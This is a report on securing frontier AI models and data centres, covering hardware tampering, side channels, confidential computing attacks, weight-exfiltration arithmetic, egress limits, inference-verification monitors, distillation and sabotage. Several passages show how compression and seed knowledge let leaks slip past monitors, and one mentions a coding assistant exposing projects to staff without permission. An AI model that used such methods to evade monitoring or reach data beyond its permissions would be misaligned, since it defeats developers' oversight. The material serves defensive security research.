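| Board assembly | An added or substituted part | Disputed reports about Supermicro | X-rays and inspection of sample boards |
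| Firmware and updates | The code on the chip | Malware in Asus's official update tool, 2019 | Signed firmware, checked again on arrival |
| Shipping | The finished machine | NSA interception of network equipment | Sealed packaging and tracked deliveries |
| Installation and repair | Replacement parts and their firmware | Eclypsium's 2019 cloud demonstration | Reloaded firmware and a record of who handled the part |

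The best evidence of tampering with equipment on its way to a customer concerns the United States. Documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe NSA staff intercepting network equipment bound for foreign targets, installing implants and sending it on. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence also secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to more than 100 countries. Neither case involved AI hardware, but both methods worked against governments that were trying to protect secrets.

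The evidence about Supermicro is much weaker. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to the company's server boards during manufacture. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

Tampering inside a chip would be harder to find than an extra part on a circuit board. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) showed how a malicious circuit could leak a model through a device's normal Wi-Fi transmissions. The circuit increased the logic in use on their test board by only about 1 per cent. The demonstration used two small radio boards, one to leak the model and one to receive it. The first had no room for an AI accelerator, so the team supplied the weights from outside.

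The circuit leaked one byte per transmission. With a fast, stable connection, it could leak the largest of the four test models within two hours. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would need 10^12 transmissions. At an assumed 3,000 a second, that would take

10^12 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or more than ten years.

AI accelerators in data centres don't normally have Wi-Fi. The experiment is good evidence that a malicious circuit can be very small, but not that this method would work on a large model. A circuit that leaked a short encryption key would be more useful to an attacker.

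Attackers can alter a supplier's software more easily than its chips. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Someone using a false identity had spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained the tool. Inspecting every board in a data centre would not have revealed the back door, but the engineer noticed unusually slow logins before the altered version had reached most production systems.

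### How much comes from China

The most expensive parts of an AI server mostly come from outside China. Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's leading chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory attached to them. Chinese companies are important suppliers of circuit boards and of optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light so that data can travel between racks. China's position is strongest in power equipment. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the country dominates much of the hardware and software needed to expand the American power grid.

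Dependence on Chinese parts is hard to quantify. IAPS wants the US Commerce Department to map it comprehensively, which suggests that the government does not have a complete picture. Counting the parts would not help much, because the risks differ by part. Transceivers carry data and have their own firmware, so a tampered one might help a spy, though encrypting the traffic would limit the damage. Batteries don't handle model data, but they can fail. A supplier can also stop delivering a part. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* examines whether supply problems with electrical equipment could prevent the American grid from meeting AI demand by 2030.

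No public case shows that China altered a component in an AI data centre. The closest claims concern power equipment. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters and batteries. The report did not establish who had put them there or why. The case for avoiding Chinese parts therefore depends mainly on inference. China's intelligence services are capable, Chinese law can compel companies to help them, and a well-hidden alteration might never be found. These are good reasons for caution, particularly with parts that carry data or control power. But a Chinese exporter caught tampering would lose customers around the world, so Beijing has reason to use this method sparingly.

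China has similar worries about American parts. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips have any, and the regulator did not publish evidence. American agencies are banning some foreign-made equipment used in data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's alert. It cites additions to the Covered List, the Federal Communications Commission's register of equipment it considers a security risk.

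### Power, timing and radio emissions

A side channel is information that hardware gives off unintentionally. A chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it is processing, its circuits emit faint radio waves, and some operations take longer than others. An attacker who measures these effects may be able to work out a secret without reading the memory that holds it.

The attacks that came closest to stealing whole models worked on small devices. In the BarraCUDA project, European researchers recovered a neural network's weights by measuring radio emissions from Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are made for robots and cameras. Researchers at North Carolina State University used emissions from Google's Coral Edge TPU to recover a model's structure, but not its weights. That chip is far smaller than the TPUs in Google's data centres.

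Attacks on data-centre hardware have revealed less. In 2023, Dutta and colleagues showed that, on an Nvidia DGX-1 server with eight GPUs, a program on one GPU could spy on another GPU by timing its own access to that GPU's cache, a small store of recently used data. They could identify which application was running and estimate the size of one layer of a small neural network. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) concludes that timing attacks on shared connections reveal only coarse properties, such as a model's size or architecture.

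In November 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that an eavesdropper could often identify the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from the size and timing of its data packets. Several providers responded by adding random text to disguise the packet sizes. The attacker needs access only to the network traffic, not the data centre, but cannot learn the model's weights this way.

In a data centre, side channels are probably a more realistic way to steal encryption keys than model weights. A two-terabyte file of weights contains about 1.6 × 10^13 bits, some 60 billion times as many as a 256-bit key. A signal too faint and noisy to carry the whole file might still reveal the key that decrypts it. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels and that the secrecy of its designs makes independent research difficult. The lack of a published attack on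 the weights in a leading AI chip is therefore only mildly reassuring. Operators can reduce the risk by shielding equipment and keeping unapproved people and devices away from the racks. Chip makers can design encryption circuits whose timing and power use do not depend on the key.

### How confidential computing releases a key

Confidential computing lets a developer run a model on a cloud company's machines without trusting that company's administrators. The server's processor creates a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the processor. The cloud company's software, which could normally read that memory, gets only scrambled data. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips extend the protection to the GPU, so data moving between the processor and the GPU is also encrypted.

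The next step is attestation, which checks that the machine is running approved software. As the protected virtual machine starts, the hardware computes hashes of the virtual machine's firmware and software and signs them with a secret key. The GPU produces its own signed report. The developer's verification server checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, then compares the hashes with those of approved versions.

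The weights are stored encrypted on the site's disks. If both reports pass, the developer's key server sends the decryption key, itself encrypted so that only that virtual machine can read it. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU. If a hash belongs to altered firmware or an outdated driver, the server can refuse to send the key.

Jain and colleagues explain that GPU memory holds the weights unencrypted while the model runs, because the chip reads them constantly and decrypting them each time would be too slow. Access controls keep other programs out, but an attacker who bypassed those controls could read the weights.

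The largest protected area covers a single rack, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, and excludes the network between racks. One machine without the protection breaks the guarantee for the whole group. Jain and colleagues report that the protection adds a delay of roughly 10 to 20 per cent and that most models still run without it. Even so, a group of more than 20 experts and leaders ranked its adoption fourth in importance among AI security measures in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

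### Attacks on protected memory

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing that required physical access to a server. In each, they placed a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket.

| Attack | Researchers | Memory | Approximate equipment cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham | DDR4 | $50 |
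| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | DDR4 | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix | DDR5 | Under $1,000 |

TEE.fail matters most for AI because it works on DDR5 memory, which current servers use. The processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result. The researchers watched for repeated patterns and recovered the secret keys that Intel's processors use to sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can forge a report for a machine that has no protection. The researchers showed that this also undermines Nvidia's confidential computing, because its guarantee depends partly on the processor's report.

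An attacker might not have to enter the data centre. If a developer accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, an attacker could buy a server, extract its key in private and use it to request the weights. Developers can reduce this danger by accepting reports only from individual processors they know are installed at a particular site.

The makers did not promise a fix. Intel and AMD said their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no mitigation. Nvidia said that physical controls reduce the risk. The companies had excluded such attacks before the researchers published. But customers who rent machines with these protections because they distrust the operator may not have realised how much they still depended on the operator's guards and technicians.

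Confidential computing is still useful against attackers who have only software access, including a remote intruder with a cloud administrator's account and a hostile customer on the same machine. It does much less against a technician who can open the server, or a state that can order the operator to allow it. Locked racks, cameras and requiring technicians to work in pairs can reduce some of this remaining risk.

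### Scrambling weights in GPU memory

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to protect the model weights that confidential computing leaves readable in GPU memory. Software normally stores weights in long, orderly stretches of memory, so a thief who copies the raw contents can work out where each layer begins and how the pieces fit together. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents across memory in two-megabyte blocks. The GPU keeps a map of the blocks, so the model runs as before. CloakLM also fills the connection between the processor and the GPU with meaningless traffic to slow copying.

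The researchers tested CloakLM on Nvidia L40S GPUs, which are data-centre chips but not the kind that leading developers use for their largest models. The test models had between 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. Using a known technique, the researchers copied GPU memory and tried different arrangements of the pieces until the model gave a correct answer. Without CloakLM, they reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours, which was 16 of the 32 layers in the smallest model. With CloakLM, they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time.

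The arithmetic explains why. Sixty-four megabytes makes 32 blocks, which can go in

32! ≈ 2.6 × 10^35 different orders.

Nobody can try every way of putting the blocks together. But the blocks are still readable, and an attacker might use patterns in the numbers to work out which ones belong together, as someone might reassemble a shredded letter. The team did not test such an attack. An eight-hour test can't show that reconstruction would cost more than training an equivalent model, which is the team's stated aim.

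The team's second test, which simulated a thief physically tapping the connection between the processor and the GPU, was weaker. The researchers lacked the hardware to record real traffic, and their target was a small image-type network that sorts inputs into two classes. CloakLM reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.5, no better than guessing. Nobody has yet published the same test on a large language model with a real tap.

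CloakLM added no measurable delay once a model was running, although loading a model with 30 billion parameters took 35.5 seconds longer. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which is still not long. The design also assumes that the server's operating system is trustworthy, and an intruder who controls it could read the map of the blocks and put them back in order. CloakLM therefore makes most sense as an addition to confidential computing. It is also only for models that are serving users, because the team left training for later work.

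### Dedicated modules for weights

A secure weight module would keep the weights inside hardware that resists tampering and has no function for exporting them. The closest existing product is the hardware security module, which banks use to protect encryption keys. A bank's computer sends the module a message to sign and receives the signature, but never the key.

Enclosing a model in a protected module is much harder than enclosing a cryptographic key. A key takes up a few dozen bytes, whereas two terabytes of weights would fill at least 11 GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and users' requests would need more space. The module would have to enclose all those chips, their connections and their cooling, and there would have to be a safe way to repair them. A smaller module could guard only the decryption key, but the decrypted weights would then be readable on the GPUs outside it.

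The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked such a module eighth in importance. The entry describes it as something still to be designed and built, so there is no finished product to test for resistance to attack. A first prototype might protect a single small model, so that independent testers could try to break into it before a developer used it for anything valuable. RAND has applied a similar idea to an entire inference data centre and thinks operators could build one with existing technology.

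## Copying model weights and the cheaper substitutes

An intruder who reaches a model's weights, whether through a stolen account or a hardware flaw, still has to get them out. The files are so large that this takes time, and defenders can try to slow the transfer enough for someone to notice. Rivals who use a model's answers to copy its abilities, or who steal the methods behind it, need far less data and mostly avoid this problem.

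### How long a copy takes

Four quantities determine the copying time:

time = (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ (compression factor × transfer rate)

Parameters are the individual weights. The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. A model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up

10^12 × 16 = 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or 2 terabytes.

Copying 2 terabytes of model weights without compression takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. A security team could easily miss the faster transfer if it ran overnight, but would have more than two weeks to notice the slower one.

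To set an egress limit, a defender works backwards. Suppose the security team wants at least 90 days to find an intruder, and assumes the thief can shrink the file fourfold. Ninety days is about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, so the highest safe rate is

1.6 × 10^13 ÷ (4 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 5 × 10^5 bits per second,

or roughly 5.6 gigabytes a day. The attraction of such a cap is that the defender doesn't have to guess how the attacker will operate. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have sent out more than 10 gigabytes of weights, as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, point out.

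The upload cap has to hold even when the attacker controls the servers behind it. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 Redwood Research proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, therefore counts outgoing data with separate, very simple equipment on the outgoing cable. Several independent devices would each measure the traffic, and the cable would be physically unable to carry much more than the limit. These measures would not stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, so Greenblatt also wanted the building to have one entrance and everyone who leaves to be searched.

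A cluster that only trains models might be able to operate while sending out no more than 5.6 gigabytes of data a day. But sending the finished weights over the network at that rate would take almost a year, so Greenblatt suggests physically carrying them to the next site.

### Why serving users puts a floor under the limit

An egress limit cannot be lower than the traffic a site needs to send users their answers. *text compression can help secure model weights*, a post accompanying the 2026 paper, roughly estimates that the whole of OpenAI sends 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model's weights take up about 1 terabyte. On those figures, an egress limit alone would delay a thief by one day, or by two days for the 2-terabyte model above. A reader of the post extrapolated from token counts that Google had published and estimated 1 to 10 terabytes per data centre per day, with a similar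 range for the weights, so the ratio of weights to daily traffic may be roughly right even if both figures are far off.

Somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, as another reader objected, but the thief might not need to displace any requests. The limit has to allow for peaks in traffic. If the peak is twice the average, the spare capacity over a day equals a normal day's traffic, and a thief who used only that capacity could copy the 2 terabytes in two days without delaying any answers.

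The minimum amount of data a service must send out rises steeply when it offers more than text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a user who reads ten pages of generated text a day receives 240,000 bits. One image a day raises this to about 12 million bits, and half an hour of speech raises it to more than 240 million. A developer can avoid some of this increase by generating images and speech on other servers, so that the machines holding the language model send out only text.

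Developers can also compress the text a model produces. In Greenblatt's design, an inner data centre holds the valuable model and an outer one serves users. Both also run a weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate, to predict each next word. The inner site then sends only the information needed to correct those predictions, and the outer site reconstructs the full answer.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tested this kind of compression on real chatbot conversations. A general model with 7 billion parameters reduced the text to 18 per cent of its original size. Versions adapted to particular topics reduced it to 9 per cent, or 10 per cent when the system had to choose the version from the user's prompt alone. These results fall well short of the hundredfold reduction Greenblatt had thought plausible. Even with the adapted versions, the two days in the example would become about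 20.

The same team also tested a more extreme method, in which Anthropic's small model Haiku attempted each problem and then sent the larger Opus ten yes-or-no questions, so that only ten bits per problem had to leave the protected side. Haiku corrected 23 to 72 per cent of its initial wrong answers on the easier problem sets and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones. On the easier sets, it did nearly as well by answering its own questions. The team says the method is not ready for production.

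Greenblatt guessed that the whole approach had about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and a 60 per cent chance of at least being a useful line of defence. Greenblatt disclaimed expertise in security, and the guesses predate most of the growth in AI use. Greenblatt also acknowledged that even with a perfect limit, an intruder could use the model where it is, without copying it.

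In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced that the company had implemented preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth, among more than 100 security controls. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough to make copying the weights undetected very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet. It did not publish the rates. It reported that setting the limits had also helped by forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

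### The compression study

All these calculations depend on how far a thief can shrink the weights. Companies that serve models already compress them by a factor of two to four, but the compressed model has to run quickly. A thief can accept a file that takes time and computing power to repair before it works. In January 2026, Brown and colleagues published an attempt to measure how much more compression this allows.

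The researchers replaced groups of weights with entries from a much smaller table of typical values. This loses detail, so they then trained the restored model briefly to recover what it had lost. They tested two of Alibaba's open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Guessing on MMLU scores 25 per cent.

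The smaller model scored 56.5 before compression, 54.9 at 1.15 bits per parameter and 48.4 at 0.58 bits. The team calls the 1.15-bit version 16-fold compression, though 16 ÷ 1.15 is nearer 14. A version that started from random weights and got the same repair training scored 25.6, so the abilities came from the compressed weights rather than the repair. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the original training data.

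The larger model did worse, falling from 70.5 to 61.2 at 2.26 bits per parameter and to 48.5 at about 1.5. But the team repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller model got, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether large models are harder to compress. The team suspects they are easier, because the weights of Meta's Llama-3-70B stayed close to their original values down to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold compression. But nobody tested the compressed model on an exam afterwards, and a small average error in the weights doesn't guarantee that a model still works.

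Applied to the trillion-parameter example, the study's compression levels give these copying times:

| Bits per parameter | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | Evidence that the model survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | Uncompressed |
| 4 | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | Companies serve models at this size |
| 2.26 | 283 GB | 38 minutes | 2.6 days | Qwen2-7B lost 9.3 points |
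| 1.15 | 144 GB | 19 minutes | 1.3 days | Qwen2-1.5B lost 1.6 points |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | No test of abilities |

Brown and colleagues made their own estimate of how long it would take to copy a model of GPT-4's reputed size, 1.8 trillion parameters. They assumed that the thief controls 200,000 user accounts and can use a tenth of the data sent to those accounts. If users receive text and one image a day, copying the model would take 118 days without compression and under four days with it. If users receive only text, it would take more than 16 years without compression and about six months with it.

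These times assume 32-fold compression, or half a bit per parameter, which is more than even the small model could take without an obvious loss. At 14-fold compression, the text-and-image theft takes about eight days and the text-only theft about 14 months. The study's main finding, that compression cuts the time from months to days, therefore holds for services that send images, if its assumptions about accounts are right. The team also assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, regardless of how much data the thief took, and did not account for the computation needed to compress a huge model on a machine that someone else is monitoring.

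The study tried three defences that change the model itself. Training the weights to be less regular made them only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. The second defence constantly rearranged the weights so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. This was also weak, because the team found a way to undo the rearrangement for a single layer with little computation, though recovering a whole model was much harder. Brown and colleagues preferred a watermark, a hidden code in the weights that records which data centre a copy came from and when, although it only helps to trace a theft after it has happened. The watermark took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but a thief repairing a compressed model would train it on about 800 times as many tokens. The team did not test deliberate removal.

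### Checking that outgoing data is genuine

A defender can also try to check that the model really wrote the outgoing text. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposed an early version of this idea, in which a small language model reads outgoing text and flags anything improbable. This takes little compute, but it catches only text that looks odd.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a stricter check. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can work out which token should come next, so a separate, trusted server repeats some of the work and compares the results. Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the server can process the finished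 text all at once instead of token by token.

Tiny rounding differences between chips complicate the comparison. They sometimes tip a close choice between two tokens, so even uncompromised servers produce some mismatches. The team measured how often this happens and calculated how much information an attacker could send without exceeding that rate. For the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was under 0.5 per cent of the traffic, which would slow a thief by a factor of more than 200. Copying a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the rate of false alarms as under 1 per cent in its abstract and as 0.01 per cent later on, a large difference for a service that produces trillions of tokens.

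Compressing a model undoes much of the gain from limiting how much data a thief can take. If a thief could take only 0.5 per cent of a terabyte of daily traffic, or 5 gigabytes a day, copying the 2-terabyte model would take 400 days. Copying a version compressed to 144 gigabytes would take only 29. Whether the thief would still want the model by then depends on how fast models improve. The computing used for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, on top of the gains from better algorithms. If both trends continued, the best new models would have about four times as much effective computing power after 200 days, but only a quarter more after 29.

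Deciding when to raise the alarm is difficult because a busy service will eventually produce a suspicious-looking token by chance. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine weak evidence from many answers. Their monitor starts with a score of 1, raises it when mismatches are more frequent or harder to explain innocently than in honest traffic, and lowers it otherwise. It sounds an alarm at 200, a score that honest traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching, however long the monitor runs. The team allowed another 0.5 per cent for errors in measuring normal behaviour, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. This guarantee holds only while the mix of prompts, the model and the serving software stay the same as when the team took those measurements.

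The monitor caught all 1,000 simulated leaks on each of four models, typically within 6 to 14 answers, when the attacker did not know the seeds. The simplest form of the earlier check, which raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, missed all of those leaks and flagged every honest stream. Against an attacker who knew the seeds, the monitor still caught every leak of about 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught no leaks of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers.

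At 0.030 bits per token, leaking even the most compressed usable copy of the trillion-parameter model would take about 38 trillion tokens of answers. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, or about 30 answers of the length used in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that checking can limit this channel but not close it. A developer that relies on checking should keep keys and other short secrets off the servers that answer users.

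### The record on weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. As far as is publicly known, that was still true of leading developers' models in early December 2026, but Google has described extortion cases in which other AI models were stolen. The finding does not count leaks, such as the leak of Meta's LLaMA.

This record is weak evidence that nobody has tried, or even that nobody has succeeded. Owners may not notice a theft, or may keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did about the 2023 intrusion into its systems. A state that stole a model for its own use would have no reason to publish it. But a company that suddenly offered a near-copy of a rival's model would attract attention, and the rival's engineers could compare the two.

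States may also have less need to steal weights than the security literature suggests, because they can get much of the benefit more cheaply.

### Distillation through ordinary access

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make small ones that behave like large ones. A rival can do it without access to the weights, using any model it can query, by collecting the answers and using them as training data.

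On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling AI models on an industrial scale, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say that the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges, starting in late 2024 or earlier, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

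| Company | Period alleged | What the agencies allege |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Trained R1 and V3 on data from models of all four American families |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 or earlier | Used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Improved its models with data from Claude models and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Improved M2 with data from Claude and Gemini models |
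| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Improved Step 4 with data from Claude and GPT-5 models |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, and data from Claude Opus |

American developers do not offer these models in China. According to the agencies, the companies got around this through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries, and cut their costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them. This violates the developers' terms of use, but it is different from breaking into a data centre.

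The agencies recommend three measures. Developers should look for unusual accounts, such as new ones that immediately reach their maximum usage. They should subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. They should also share information with cloud companies and resellers, because a campaign spread over several services may look harmless on each one. With the second measure, a developer that suspects the wrong customer will give worse answers to someone who paid for good ones. The agencies also say that distillers check the quality of the answers they receive.

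China rejected the accusations the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that China's AI development came from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* in the state newspaper Global Times, add that the ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

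Stan (2026) observes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry answered none of the allegations about particular companies. As of 10 September, Stan knew of no public rebuttal from the companies either. But Chen and Li have a point when they complain that the agencies provided no evidence. The advisory names models and dates but includes no account records or samples that an outsider could check. Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have such records, have made similar accusations, but they compete with the companies they accuse.

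Some of the advisory's details are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek collected its data by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, yet their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later that year. DeepSeek may have used them for updated versions, but the advisory doesn't say so. The list for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. Neither point refutes the main accusation, which is believable because distillation is easy, but they are a reason not to rely on the individual entries.

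The advisory's larger claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, not a supplement to it. It calls DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the value of distilled data. DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that it spent well over $500 million on hardware. A company that was simply copying would probably not need that much hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's results at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models.

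An egress limit does not stop distillation, because the attacker collects answers that the developer intends to send, and a billion tokens is only a few gigabytes of text. However, the answers do not contain the model itself. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models have usually performed significantly worse than the originals, and that attackers with ordinary access have recovered the exact weights of only the final layer of a language model.

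### Insights that leak in conversation

Algorithmic insights can be smaller still. Even a training system of 50,000 lines of code, at around 40 characters a line, would take less than two seconds to send at 10 megabits per second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude in their July 2026 study that insights have no natural "size defense", and many can be transferred without a network.

Of the study's 44 attack vectors, most come from RAND's earlier list for weights. Six are new:

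- getting people to reveal insights in conversation
- learning them from former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

Most of these would be of little use for stealing terabytes of weights, but they may be enough on their own for obtaining insights. For example, an engineer who mentions at a conference that an approach failed has saved a competitor from having to try it.

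The study's experts worried most about people. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because such attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They also pointed to a newer risk inside companies, where a coding assistant with access to all the code may show employees work from projects they have no permission to see.

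The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and system access only to the parts of the work they need. This hampers research, because people get ideas from one another's projects. It also can't protect insights that the finished product reveals. Once OpenAI had released a model that reasoned at length before answering, every competitor knew without spying that this worked.

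The ratings behind these findings are less firm than those for weights. Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They gave yes-or-no judgements, which RAND converted to a five-point scale. But the general conclusion hardly depends on the scores, because it follows from the size of the secrets and how many people know them.

### What each route gives a rival

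Only stolen weights give a rival the whole model, including unreleased versions and abilities that the developer blocks for ordinary users. The rival can run the model in private, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and keep using it after the developer discovers the theft. A military or intelligence service that wanted to use a leading model without the developer watching would get much less from the substitutes.

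Distillation lets a rival train its own model to reproduce the behaviour it chooses to ask about. It is the only one of the three routes that requires no secret access, and the rival can repeat it with each new release for the price of the subscriptions. But the rival can copy only from models the developer has already put on sale, and it loses its source if the developer manages to cut it off.

A stolen insight improves the rival's later models and may put them ahead of the developer's released models, which distillation alone cannot do. A thief who cannot apply the insight could sell it to someone who can.

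| | Stolen weights | Distillation | Stolen insights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data to move | Hundreds of gigabytes or more | Gigabytes of ordinary answers | A sentence to a few megabytes |
| What the rival must supply | Chips to run the model | A base model, chips for training, continued access | Chips, data and engineers |
| Covers unreleased work | Yes | No | Yes |
| Effect of an egress limit | Can delay it by days or months | None | Almost none |
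| Public record | No confirmed theft from a leading developer | American accusations, which China denies | Linwei Ding's conviction, and the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI |

A rival can also combine weight theft, recipe theft and distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to train them, and a company that had obtained a competitor's training recipe could include distilled answers in the training data.

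## Sabotage of data centres and training runs

A state that can't copy a rival's model, or has no use for a copy, may still want to hold the rival back. It can stop the machines in a data centre, or it can corrupt a training run so that the machines keep running but produce a worse model. Operators notice a stoppage almost at once and mainly lose time, but corruption can go unnoticed for weeks, or until customers are already using the model.

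### Stopping the machines

A training cluster needs constant electricity and cooling. Transformers reduce the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. If the grid fails, batteries supply power for a few minutes until generators start. Pumps and chillers remove heat, and if they stop, the chips slow down and then switch off to avoid damage. Programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers, run much of this equipment. Harris and Harris think the industry underestimates the risk of attackers getting in through these controllers.

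How long an outage lasts depends mostly on whether equipment is damaged. In November 2025 an accidental cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago halted trading on CME's futures exchange for about ten hours. An attacker who switched off the cooling without damaging it might cause a similar delay. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and engineers restored it within six hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

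A cyberattack can also destroy equipment. In a 2007 test, the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by sending commands over a network. The length of the outage then depends on spare parts. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that buyers of large power transformers waited an average of about 128 weeks. An operator with a spare or a second connection to the grid could recover far sooner. When gunmen damaged 17 transformers at California's Metcalf substation in 2013, the utility rerouted power around it, avoided a major blackout and finished repairs in 27 days.

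Operators can keep the control systems off the internet and the office network, and train staff to run the equipment manually. Isolation helps but does not protect them completely. Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached isolated controllers at an Iranian nuclear plant and damaged centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Temperature and power sensors that do not report through the same controllers would make such deception harder.

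### Gladstone AI's claim of cheap attacks

The best-known claim that an attacker with a small budget could close an AI data centre for months comes from Gladstone AI, an American firm that advises the US government on AI security. Its founders, Harris and Harris, spent a year on the study, which they published in April 2025, and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data-centre executives. In November 2024 they and former special forces operators toured a data centre that housed AI clusters.

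One of the operators told Harris and Harris that a strike could destroy a key component for under $20,000. The data centre's security lead thought it would take at least six months, and perhaps a year, to get the site running again. In Harris and Harris's summary, an attack with a budget of $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for over six months. They also report that simple, cheap additions could block the lowest-cost versions of the attack.

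They blacked out the component, the method and most of the security lead's explanation, and randomised the length of the blacked-out passages so readers can't guess words from the gaps. The redactions are sensible if the weakness is real, but they mean outsiders can't tell whether the attack would work, whether the price includes planning and people, or whether the six months assumes that the operator has no spare. The outage estimate comes from one person at one site. The passage is about physical security, so it isn't evidence of what a hacker could do remotely.

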